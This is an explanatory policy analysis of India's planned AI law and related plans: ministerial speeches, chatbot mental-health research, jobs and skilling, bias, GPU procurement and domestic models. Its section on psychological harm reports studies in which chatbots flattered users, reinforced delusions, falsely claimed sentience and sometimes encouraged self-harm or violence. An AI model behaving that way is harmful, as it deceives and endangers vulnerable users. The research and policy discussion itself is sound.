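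The guidelines recommended amending existing Acts. With a few clauses, Parliament could define AI developers and deployers in the IT Act, extend the Consumer Protection Act to software and free services, and state in the Copyright Act whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. Companies could still rely on years of court decisions about the unchanged parts, and India would not need to build a new regulator.

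But three ministries, each with its own priorities, administer those three Acts. The overdue copyright paper shows how easily one part of the work can be delayed while the others go ahead. The IT Act is also a poor place for duties on developers, since its rules for online companies are designed for those that handle other people's content. Parliament would have to add definitions, duties, tests and penalties for AI, which together would make up most of a new law.

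Sector regulators could start writing AI rules without waiting for Parliament. The risk of an AI system depends heavily on what people use it for, and the RBI, for example, understands lending far better than a new AI regulator would. The RBI can already inspect a bank's credit model and order the bank to stop using it. A mistake in one sector's rules would also not spread to the rest of the economy.

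Sector rules do little about a general-purpose chatbot that gives both medical and legal advice. The RBI also cannot order a foreign developer to fix its model. It can only make Indian banks stop buying the model, though losing every bank in India would give most developers a good reason to fix it.

Combining a short Act with sector rules looks more practical than any of these options alone. Parliament would decide the questions that rules cannot, mainly who counts as a developer or deployer, who is liable and what developers must test. Sector regulators would supervise particular uses. The danger is that a short Act may leave too much to later rules. The DPDP Act left a great deal to them, and companies' main duties under it have still not begun more than three years after Parliament passed it. An AI Act written the same way could leave the patient in Pune waiting just as long and give MeitY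 wide powers to decide later what the law requires.

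## What the minister announced in October 2026

Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper on 8 October 2026 at the India launch of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report. MeitY had been talking about new AI legislation since the summer, and he now gave a list of subjects and a deadline. He spoke again on 23 October at a summit held by the news broadcaster NDTV, where he was more definite about a law but vaguer about the date.

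"I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said in the first speech, according to Rediff. Taken literally, this means he had not yet asked MeitY for the paper he was promising within a month. This may only have been his phrasing, since Krishnan had said in July that the ministry would begin drafting AI regulation. The phrase "regulation-focused" suggests that the ministry would ask the public how to regulate AI rather than whether to.

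### The subjects of the paper

Vaishnaw called "safety related to AI use" the most important point. This could mean requiring a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis, or requiring a developer to test a model before releasing it. The word "use" suggests the first, which would fit the 2025 guidelines' policy of regulating uses rather than the underlying technology, but one word in a speech is weak evidence. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, paraphrased the same item as "safety and security in AI", which isn't limited to use.

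The New Indian Express also lists cybersecurity among the consultation paper's subjects, but does not report whether Vaishnaw meant attacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI or attacks on AI systems themselves. Preventing AI-assisted attacks calls for rules on what models may help people do and who gets access to them, while preventing attacks on AI systems calls for rules on how companies protect their own systems.

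He described the harm from deepfakes in more detail than any other harm. He called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said that their quality keeps improving, and that people believe them and "get lured into doing wrong things and believing wrong things". The reports mention no new measure against deepfakes. The February rules already require labels, checks on uploads and fast removal, so a useful paper would have to explain where those rules fall short. It could, for example, propose letting victims sue whoever made the fake, or placing duties on companies whose video generators fall outside the definition of an intermediary.

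The item on mental health is vaguer. According to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*, Vaishnaw said people had associated AI with certain psychological disorders and indicated that the consultation would look into this. The New Indian Express also lists "psychological disorders". Neither newspaper reports him naming a disorder, a product or an age group, and IANS's account omits the subject. It is unclear from these reports whether the government is worried about children, users who become dependent on a chatbot, or something else.

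Two further items are inclusion and skilling, the usual Indian term for job training, which Aryan expands to "skilling and reskilling". On inclusion, Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw wanted no section of society left behind as AI-driven changes accelerate. Both items are hard to picture as regulation, because governments usually train people by paying for courses, not by placing duties on AI companies. A law could make employers that replace staff with AI pay to retrain them, but nobody reported Vaishnaw proposing anything like that.

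The last item was a human-first approach. Vaishnaw said, "Humanity has to be the most important part". This is hard to disagree with. It repeats the guidelines' "People First" principle but leaves out its one concrete idea, that humans should keep final control of AI systems where possible. Vaishnaw did discuss human control two weeks later.

The reports do not describe a duty, test or limit on any of these subjects that a company could start preparing for. That is understandable in a speech announcing a consultation, but it means the list shows only what worries the minister.

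### Technology alongside the law

Vaishnaw said that AI and other technologies "cannot be regulated by law alone" and need a techno-legal solution. He said the government had "always maintained" this.

The government has used the term for some time. Its Digital India website lists "techno-legal governance" among the themes of the minister's panel discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. But he used to present the approach as an alternative to relying on legislation. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* quotes him, before the February summit, contrasting India with countries that treat AI safety as a legal problem, "believing a law will ensure safety". In Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, he said that "whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation", while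 Europe tilted towards "regulation, laws, and regulatory bodies".

Technical tools had earlier been part of the argument for not passing a new law. By October 2026, the minister was presenting them as something to combine with regulation. Because the slogan stayed the same, this change in policy looks smaller than it was.

Few people would dispute that regulating AI requires both laws and technical tools. Software can help detect a fake video, for example, but a law is needed to establish who must take it down. Even the European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards. It is harder to settle how to divide the work between the law and the tools.

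Vaishnaw's formula would fit either writing technical tests into law or leaving them to a technical body. Suppose Parliament required developers to test whether a new model helps people write malicious software. A test set out in the Act would probably be obsolete within a year. Letting a technical body choose and update the test would be more practical, but it would give that body a great deal of power over which models reach the market.

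### Industry's share of the responsibility

Vaishnaw's second claim was that industry has to take most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. The New Indian Express quoted him as saying, "The industry has to take the primary responsibility." Free Press Journal quoted him as saying, "The bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry." He may have made the point twice, or the newspapers may have recorded the same remark differently.

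The difference in wording matters less than the meaning of "responsibility". Take a swindler who uses a company's app to clone a woman's voice and then persuades her father to send money. There are at least three ways to make the company responsible:

- Parliament could make it liable, so that the father can sue it for his loss.
- A regulator could require it to block cloning without the speaker's consent, and punish it if it does not, whether or not anyone loses money.
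- The industry could write its own code of practice and promise to follow it.

These options would cost the company very different amounts. Aryan's report describes "a significant role for industry in implementing these guidelines", which sounds closer to the second or third option than to the first. The third would change little, since the 2025 guidelines already recommended codes of practice and other voluntary measures for companies.

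A good argument for starting with industry is that the company that built the voice app knows how it works, can see how customers use it and can change it overnight, while a ministry can do none of these things. But the company profits from the app, and a safeguard that annoys honest customers costs it money, so it needs a reason to add one, such as a fine or a lawsuit. Vaishnaw does not say in any of the reports what that reason would be.

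The minister listed cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes as the risks that industry should address. Skilling and inclusion are missing from that list, which suggests he sees them as the government's work, although he may not have repeated every item.

### Consultation paper or draft regulations

Reports of the first speech differ on what the government was about to publish. Most call it a consultation paper, but The New Indian Express ran the headline "AI regulation framework in a month" above a story about a consultation paper. Aryan calls it a "draft consultation paper" and, in the next paragraph, says what "the draft regulations" will cover.

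A consultation paper would put India at a much earlier stage than draft regulations would. It may contain only a list of questions. Draft regulations contain the wording of each duty, so a company can check whether it already complies and a lawyer can look for loopholes.

Aryan quotes Vaishnaw as saying, "That consultation paper will form the basis for the regulations on AI." This supports the more modest reading, in which the paper comes first and the regulations later. Readers who saw only the word "framework" could easily have expected rules by November.

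The reported deadline also varies slightly. "Within a month" and Aryan's "within the next 30 days" both mean about 8 November. The IANS headline uses "next month", which would allow until the end of November, but the article itself uses "within a month" like the others.

### The speech of 23 October

At the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now come up with a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he wanted both a law and additional regulation, which probably means an Act of Parliament with more detailed rules under it. He promised the consultation paper in the "coming weeks" but gave no date.

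| | 8 October | 23 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to act | The time has come for a regulatory framework | AI's risks have crossed a "threshold" |
| Intended result | "Regulations on AI", combined with technical tools | A law and additional regulation |
| Date of the paper | Within a month | In the "coming weeks" |
| Place of humans | Humanity as "the most important part" | Human control of AI systems and their uses |
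| Other countries | No proposal reported | Shared principles for evaluating AI |

The move from "regulations" to a law is the most important difference. The first speech left open the possibility that MeitY would just keep amending the IT Rules, which it can do without Parliament. But Vaishnaw had already said in June that there was "a requirement for a new law", so on 23 October he was returning to an earlier position. The first speech may have been an exception, or he may have used "regulations" loosely.

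The minister did not say what the threshold was, and the guidelines had not set one. EconoTimes notes that he also did not explain what had prompted the new position. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot check whether AI has crossed it or tell which danger the law should deal with first.

The new timing, "coming weeks", was vaguer than the original deadline but did not openly contradict it. On 23 October MeitY still had 16 days to meet that deadline, and "coming weeks" could have meant a date within those 16 days or one as late as December. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that the paper was late.

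He was more specific about human control than before. According to Andhrajyothy's Telugu report *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control and that human safety comes first. EconoTimes reports that he wanted human oversight to cover both AI systems and how people use them. If he meant this as a legal requirement, it would go further than the guidelines' non-binding principle and would be hard to apply literally. A bank's fraud detector blocks thousands of card payments an hour, and no employee can approve each one. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which decisions need a person's approval and which need only someone who can switch the system off.

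Vaishnaw's appeal to other countries was new. According to EconoTimes, he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He probably counts India among them, since Digital India's notice of the Davos discussion places it in the "first bouquet of AI Nations".

Shared principles could prevent a lot of duplicated testing. If two governments agreed on how to measure whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, one could rely on the other's results, and India would not need to repeat every test on every foreign model. But the countries with the strongest developers compete with one another, and detailed results could reveal how capable a rival's models are. Governments also need access to the models to test them, which is harder to agree on than principles.

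EconoTimes also reports that he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but did not propose obligations for any of them. Neither EconoTimes nor Andhrajyothy reports that he mentioned deepfakes or psychological disorders that day. Both accounts are short, so the omission is weak evidence that his priorities had shifted.

Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam newspaper, also overstated the minister's announcement by reporting in its headline that a law would come soon. In its summary, it reported only that consultations on legislation would begin in the coming weeks.

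### What neither speech settled

Vaishnaw wants a law, but the reports do not specify whether that means a new Act or amendments to the IT Act, or whether it would cover AI in general or a few specific harms. He was speaking as one minister, and neither speech amounts to a cabinet decision. The government had been more guarded in its written reply to Parliament in July.

The minister said a little about who the rules would cover. Free Press Journal understood "industry" to include both businesses that develop AI and those that deploy it. That does not explain how the law would treat foreign developers, small firms or people who publish open-weight models. He described how government departments would buy AI services, but the reports do not mention whether the new rules would bind those departments.

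No report of either speech mentions penalties. The options range from losing safe harbour under the IT Rules to fines like those in the DPDP Act, which go up to 2.5 billion rupees.

He also did not name a regulator. MeitY could enforce the law itself, Parliament could create a new authority, or sector regulators such as the RBI could share the job. His earlier remarks about Europe's "regulatory bodies" suggest he would be reluctant to create a new one. The choice would influence how soon a law had any practical effect, since a new authority could wait as long for its members to be appointed as the Data Protection Board has.

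The reports of the two speeches do not mention frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, as a separate category. The call for shared principles of evaluation comes closest to addressing them, because an evaluation can test a model's abilities before anyone puts it to a particular use. Andhrajyothy opens its story with worldwide concern about models that break their limits and act in secret, but it does not attribute that concern to Vaishnaw. A law could give frontier developers extra duties, as South Korea's does, or it could apply the same rules to every model, however capable.

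## Psychological harm, skills and inclusion in the planned paper

Vaishnaw listed psychological disorders, skills training and inclusion among the paper's subjects but proposed no rules on any of them. Research on chatbots and on AI's effect on jobs gives some idea of what rules could achieve, though much of it comes from outside India.

### How chatbots can harm people

"Psychological disorders" may refer to what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which people become deluded, paranoid or suicidal over long conversations with a chatbot. Six days before the minister's speech, Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, reported on a paper by researchers in London that linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. The researchers also credited chatbots with reducing loneliness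 in the short term.

Emotional dependence is the most familiar possible mechanism. A chatbot answers patiently at any hour, and a lonely person may come to rely on it and see less of other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* with 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

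This does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the average participant used it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so it is weak evidence about people who talk to one for hours. In the randomised part of the trial, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people with text for the same amount of use, although this advantage faded with heavier use. The trial therefore offers little support for a ban on expressive voices.

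Chatbots can also do harm by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like being told they are right. In a live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they were in a conflict by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair it by about half a point. People also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were keener to use it again. A company that gives users what they prefer may therefore make sycophancy worse, and it has a commercial reason not to investigate the problem closely.

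Agreement is more dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. One user discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with the chatbot and then tried to found a church. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

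In the same logs, when users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. Moore and colleagues chose participants because they had been harmed, and recruited many through a support group, so the logs cannot show how common such cases are or whether these users would have become deluded anyway.

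Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 such users, with another model judging the replies. On measures of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, GPT-4o scored 50.3% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the replies where it had reason to, while a small Qwen model did so in only 5%.

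The rate of failing to discourage self-harm also rose with conversation length, from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts. These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The judging method also matched human labels only 77.9% of the time. The comparison between short and long conversations is still informative, because a safety test that asks only one question about suicide at the start of a conversation would miss some of the failures.

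### What is known about Indian users

*Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) includes a survey of 362 young people across India. Of these, 27.4% had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems, and 79.3% of that group (about 79 of 99 people) found it helpful. The group is small, and people may find a conversation helpful even if it harms them, since they also like sycophantic answers. The survey measured use and opinion but did not measure symptoms.

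It also reports that 63% of respondents rarely or never discussed mental health with their families, which is one reason to use chatbots. In the opinion article *ChatGPT as Therapist*, Varma (2026), a doctor, describes a student who talks to ChatGPT most nights before bed. Varma argues that such use is a symptom of an inaccessible health system and that shutting it down would be the wrong response. This seems right, if incomplete, because a chatbot that refused to discuss distress at all would be safer for its maker than for a student with nobody else to talk to.

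The American chat-log study excluded non-English conversations, so its findings may not apply to people who write in Marathi, or in Hindi with English letters. Safeguards could well be weaker in these languages because developers have less material in them for training and testing. MeitY could find out fairly cheaply by funding a version of the *DelusionEval* test in several Indian languages.

### Duties a rule could impose

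Some companies already take precautions. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT would direct people to crisis hotlines and pass some conversations about physical harm to human reviewers, and Character.AI said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. That December, 42 American state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". An Indian rule could require every company to take measures like these.

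| Possible duty | What the company would have to do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis response | Recognise talk of suicide or violence, discourage it and offer a helpline | It has to work in Indian languages and after hundreds of messages |
| Testing | Measure harmful replies in long conversations before releasing a model | Somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable |
| Honesty about being a machine | Stop the model from claiming to be conscious or in love | Some users ask for exactly this in fiction and role-play |
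| Protection of minors | Check ages and restrict companion characters | Checking children's ages means checking everyone's |
| Incident reports | Tell a regulator about deaths and serious injuries | The company often never learns what happened to a user |

Crisis response looks like the best place to start. Most people agree on what a chatbot should do when someone says they want to die, and an inspector can use a prepared set of conversations to check whether it does so. Companies could also refer people to Tele-MANAS, India's national mental health helpline. Human review is harder to justify as a general duty because it lets strangers read messages that users thought were private.

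A direct ban on sycophancy would be nearly impossible to enforce, because users are often right and a chatbot should agree with them when they are. A regulator could instead require companies to publish results on a standard sycophancy test, which would at least let parents and schools compare products. Limits on daily use have weaker support, because Fang and colleagues' trial can show little about cause and effect.

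The DPDP Act will already give children some protection from psychological harm. From May 2027 companies will need a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under 18, and the Act forbids processing that is likely to damage a child's well-being. A companion chatbot that makes a teenager dependent might break the second rule, even without a new AI law. But the consent rule could backfire, because a 16-year-old who cannot discuss depression at home is unlikely to ask a parent for permission to discuss it with a chatbot.

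### Three bills on children's online safety

During the monsoon session of 2026, from 20 July to 13 August, the parliamentary agenda included three bills on children's online safety from members outside the government. Nadkarni summarises them:

- Baijayant Panda's bill, known as the SHIELD Bill, would require a parent's authorisation before a child under 13 could open a social media or gaming account, along with age checks and tools for parental oversight.
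- Manish Tewari's Online Child Safety Bill would make platforms anticipate risks to children and reduce them through the design and operation of their services. It would also strengthen enforcement and provide help for people who had suffered harm.
- Kartikeya Sharma's bill, listed in the Rajya Sabha, would require protective default settings for younger users and restrict their access to social media during certain hours of the night.

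Nadkarni expected Parliament to take up none of them. *Functioning of Parliament during Monsoon Session 2026* (Menon, 2026) recorded that the Lok Sabha worked for only 15% of its scheduled time and, for the second session in a row, discussed no private members' business. Lokmat Times' *Child Safety Bill on social media left hanging* reported that adjournments had already twice prevented Panda from introducing the bill.

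MeitY could still draw on the bills, and Tewari's is the most useful for chatbots. A limit on social media accounts or a night-time restriction would probably not affect a child who talks to ChatGPT before bed, because a chatbot is not a social network. A duty to design services safely could cover a chatbot if the law defined "platform" widely enough, and it would suit a harm that builds up over a long conversation. But companies would know only that they had to reduce risks, not by how much, so a regulator would have to write detailed codes.

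Age limits are clearer, but enforcing them depends on knowing who is a child. WhatsApp has reportedly begun asking some Indian users for their date of birth while it looks for more private ways to confirm age. Children can easily enter a false date, and stronger checks usually involve identity documents or face scans.

### What AI is doing to jobs

Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is fairly optimistic about jobs in developing countries. The report estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive, close to the 18.7% that the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives for rich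 countries.

The difference in automation comes mainly from the kinds of work people do. Software can draft a contract or answer a customer's email, but it cannot yet harvest rice or run a tea stall. The estimates cover tasks AI could perform, not tasks employers have already automated, and they would rise if robots learned to do manual work. They are also averages for many countries, so they may not fit India, which has an unusually large industry selling office and software services abroad.

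That industry already shows signs of trouble. The World Bank cites research finding that generative AI reduced Indian job advertisements for the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace, especially for entry-level workers. Across South Asia, monthly advertisements for such occupations fell by about 20%. The effect on overall hiring was much smaller, at 1.6%, and was larger in multinationals' local offices than in purely local firms.

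Job advertisements are an imperfect measure, since firms also hire without them. The evidence on outsourcing is mixed too. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no effect.

Even a small loss of such jobs would matter a great deal to graduates, because those who cannot get a first job in software have few comparable alternatives. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses the government's labour force survey, found that employment grew between 2018 and 2025, but that much of the growth was in agricultural self-employment and low-skill work outside farming.

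### Skilled with AI, or reliant on it

Most young Indian technology workers can already use AI. On 14 July 2026 Nasscom, India's technology trade association, published an AI-Native Talent Index covering people with up to three years' experience and final-year students of computing and related engineering subjects. According to SAPinsider, a trade publication for users of SAP's business software, the index scores people on eleven dimensions, including fluency with AI tools, technical grounding and independence of thought. It places them in four tiers: AI-Aware, AI-Enabled, AI-Proficient and AI-Native, the highest.

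Nearly 70% were AI-proficient and about 23% were AI-native. These are the top two tiers, so the index does not separate people very finely. On the index, young workers were weakest in engineering judgment, technical depth and orchestration (getting several AI tools to work together).

Nasscom argues that junior engineers used to acquire judgment by writing and debugging routine code, and that AI now does much of that work. It recommends that employers replace the lost practice with simulations, mentoring and set periods of work without AI. This is plausible, but the employers Nasscom represents each have a reason to leave the training to others, because a firm that spends two years training an engineer may lose that engineer to a competitor that spent nothing.

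### What a regulation could do about skills

By late July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions and opened 27 data and AI labs, with work under way on another 188, according to Nadkarni. The *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, also calls for a coordinated national response on skilling. These programmes can teach someone to use a tool, but they can't easily give a junior engineer responsibility for a real system with an experienced colleague checking the work.

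A regulation can require all employers to provide that experience, so that none gains an advantage by poaching workers whom others have trained. India's Apprentices Act, 1961, already requires larger employers to take on apprentices. The government could adapt it for software firms, though firms that did not want apprentices might give them little to do.

Another possibility is to make companies pay when they dismiss people. The Industrial Relations Code, 2020, in force since November 2025, already requires an employer to pay fifteen days' wages towards reskilling for each worker it retrenches. That is little money for learning a new occupation. It also does nothing for graduates who were never hired, who seem from the advertising data to be the worst affected.

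The most natural skills rule for an AI law would concern safety. If the law required a person to approve an AI system's decisions about loans or diagnoses, it could also require that person to have the training and time to disagree with the system. Otherwise, the person might approve hundreds of decisions a day without checking them. Parliament could also require large employers to report how many jobs they had cut or stopped filling because of AI, which would show where the government should spend its training money.

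### Who can use AI

According to a study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while workers whom AI could help often lack reliable internet. The losses from AI may therefore come before the gains and affect different people.

Language is a further barrier. Developers train AI models mostly on data in a few languages, which is one reason India is funding its own models. Income matters because many people in developing countries own a basic phone but not a smartphone. Region matters partly because internet coverage varies and partly because state governments offer different services. In Telangana, for example, AI-generated weather forecasts helped farmers make better decisions about production and investment, according to the World Bank.

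Access to AI doesn't guarantee that people benefit from it, so a government can't judge inclusion by counting users alone. In Kenya, small business owners received advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse, mainly because their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them.

Regulation can do little to build phone masts, but it can set conditions for government services. A rule could require any AI system that handles pensions or rations to work by ordinary phone call in the state's main languages and to leave people a way to reach an official. This would slow some projects down, but it would also protect the people least able to complain when a system misinterprets what they say.

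### Biased results

AI can also work worse for some groups than for others. The standard fake-speech detector described earlier, trained on English, was 94.2% accurate on English but only 48% on Indian languages. A bank that relied on it to screen callers would protect its English-speaking customers but could not reliably protect the others.

Bias can also enter when a system relies on indirect measures. According to the World Bank, a system in Bangladesh that used mobile phone records to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods. Indian welfare departments could make the same mistake if they relied on phone records, since phone use is only a rough guide to poverty.

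Bias by caste or religion is harder to test for, because companies seldom record either and have good reasons not to. One test is to send a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in surname. If it shortlisted 300 of 1,000 CVs with surnames common among dominant castes, but only 210 of the 1,000 with surnames common among Dalits, the difference would be hard to explain by merit. Surnames are an imperfect guide to caste, and the test needs many CVs to rule out chance. It also needs access to the tool, which employers can currently refuse, though a law could require them to provide it.

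The World Bank advises governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to apply existing laws when the standards fall short. This advice is much closer to India's 2025 guidelines than to what Vaishnaw announced at the launch of the Bank's report. Existing laws can address bias only where they cover it, and Indian law on discrimination in hiring has gaps.

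## Indian models, data leaving the country and open source

Alongside the consultation paper, Vaishnaw announced that the government plans to buy AI services only from companies it has approved, guarantee years of business to firms that rent out GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and develop Indian chips. These plans were more detailed than the ones for regulation.

### Approved suppliers, guaranteed GPUs and Indian chips

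The government will "empanel", or approve in advance, startups and larger companies, and only they will be able to bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), the aim is to make departments use AI safely and within defined parameters. This would in effect regulate AI companies through government contracts, and it could start long before any new Act. For instance, the government could refuse to approve a company that had not tested its chatbot in Indian languages. But if the criteria included several years of audited accounts, most young firms would be shut out.

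The measures on GPUs are mainly about money. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private data-centre companies buy the chips and rent them to approved users, and the government pays part of the bill. The government itself now plans to buy up to five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and give it to startups and researchers as they apply, an official explained in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This would give the data-centre companies a steady income and shift the risk of low demand to the government.

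That risk is considerable. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told the same newspaper, and the government was likely to encourage the companies to sell computing time abroad. The average lowest bid in the mission's first three rounds was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour. At that price, 10,000 GPUs would cost about 50 billion rupees over five years, nearly half of the mission's budget of 103.7 billion. The government should pay less than that, because users cover part of the cost and the guarantee will be phased in.

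Newspapers differ on how many GPUs the government is buying. Business Standard reported a request for proposals for 10,000, of which the government would take 3,000 for its own use and open 7,000 to bidding. The New Indian Express quoted Vaishnaw as saying that 10,000 was the "demand estimate" and the first tender was for 5,000.

He also said that a plan for Indian-made alternatives to foreign GPUs was now "visible", "at least for the inference bit". Inference means running a finished model. It is easier to start with than training because a few chips can answer a user's question, even if slower ones take longer, while training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. On 6 November Vaishnaw said the government was finalising the plan for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.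 An Indian-designed GPU would probably still need a foreign factory, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips.

### What the IndiaAI Mission has produced

The government approved the mission in March 2024 and received more than 500 proposals for Indian models, according to the Press Information Bureau. It has chosen 20, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), citing a parliamentary reply, reported that the developers keep the intellectual property.

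Five of the 20 models were public by late July, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. They include two language models from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI. By November the startups Soket and ZenteiQ had also released models, and officials expected more over the following 12 to 15 months, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

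One official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. This figure means little without a named test. For example, an Indian model that scores 76% on an easy exam has 80% of the score of a frontier model that gets 95%, but it might still fail every long programming task that the frontier model can finish.

The government has also approved 9.318 million GPU-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects. The average is about 39,300 GPU-hours per project, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about 39 hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, also from 2024.

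| | GPU-hours | Compared with the average Indian project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average IndiaAI project | 39,300 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | 71 times |
| All 237 IndiaAI projects | 9,318,000 | 237 times |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 30,840,000 | 784 times |

So the whole allocation would pay for about three training runs like DeepSeek-V3's, excluding preliminary experiments, but less than a third of Meta's.

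The average is a poor guide to what any one project gets. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 came from government bodies, 27 from academics and researchers and five from students, according to IANS (2026). A student adapting a small model may need only a few hundred hours, while the companies training large models must need far more than the average. The published total doesn't show these companies' share, or whether all of their computing is included.

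The total is also small for the number of chips. The same IANS report put the mission's GPUs at 38,231, enough to supply 9.3 million hours in about ten days of continuous use. Either the total leaves out a lot of subsidised work, or the chips mostly serve other customers or stand idle. The official's remark about weak demand makes idle chips plausible, and it raises the question of why the government is adding 10,000 more. Getting newer chips would be one good reason, because developers want the fastest ones available.

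### What officials have said about data and open source

Officials do not appear to have commented publicly in October 2026 on data passing to foreign AI services or on open source. The closest they came was on 31 October, when Krishnan launched a handbook on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture to share data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Sharing data for training is a different problem from what happens to the questions people type into ChatGPT.

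In November, anonymous officials went further, telling Business Standard that the government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. One said it might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. There was a precedent in early 2025, when the finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. At about the same time, Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, so he has treated running a foreign open-weight model in India as an answer to privacy concerns.

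At a conference in Bengaluru on 17 November, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned that when people query a foreign AI system, their data leaves the country and helps to train better foreign models. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth. Raghavan has a commercial interest in the matter. On the same day, Sarvam announced a service that gives developers access to AI models, including foreign ones. It markets the service as an Indian alternative that runs on GPUs in India.

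### From a clerk's desk to a foreign server

Suppose a clerk in a state housing department pastes 200 letters of complaint into a foreign company's free chatbot and asks for a summary.

1. The app encrypts the letters and sends them to the company's servers, which may be in another country.
2. The server decrypts them, because the model needs readable text.
3. The model writes the summary, and the server sends it back to the clerk.
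4. The company stores the conversation for a time, and its software or staff may check it for misuse.
5. Depending on its terms and the clerk's settings, the company may use the conversation to train later models.

Raghavan is usually right about the first step, but the last one varies. Many consumer chatbots use conversations for training unless the user objects, while contracts with businesses usually forbid it. Some companies also let business customers store their data in India. This offers limited protection, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it.

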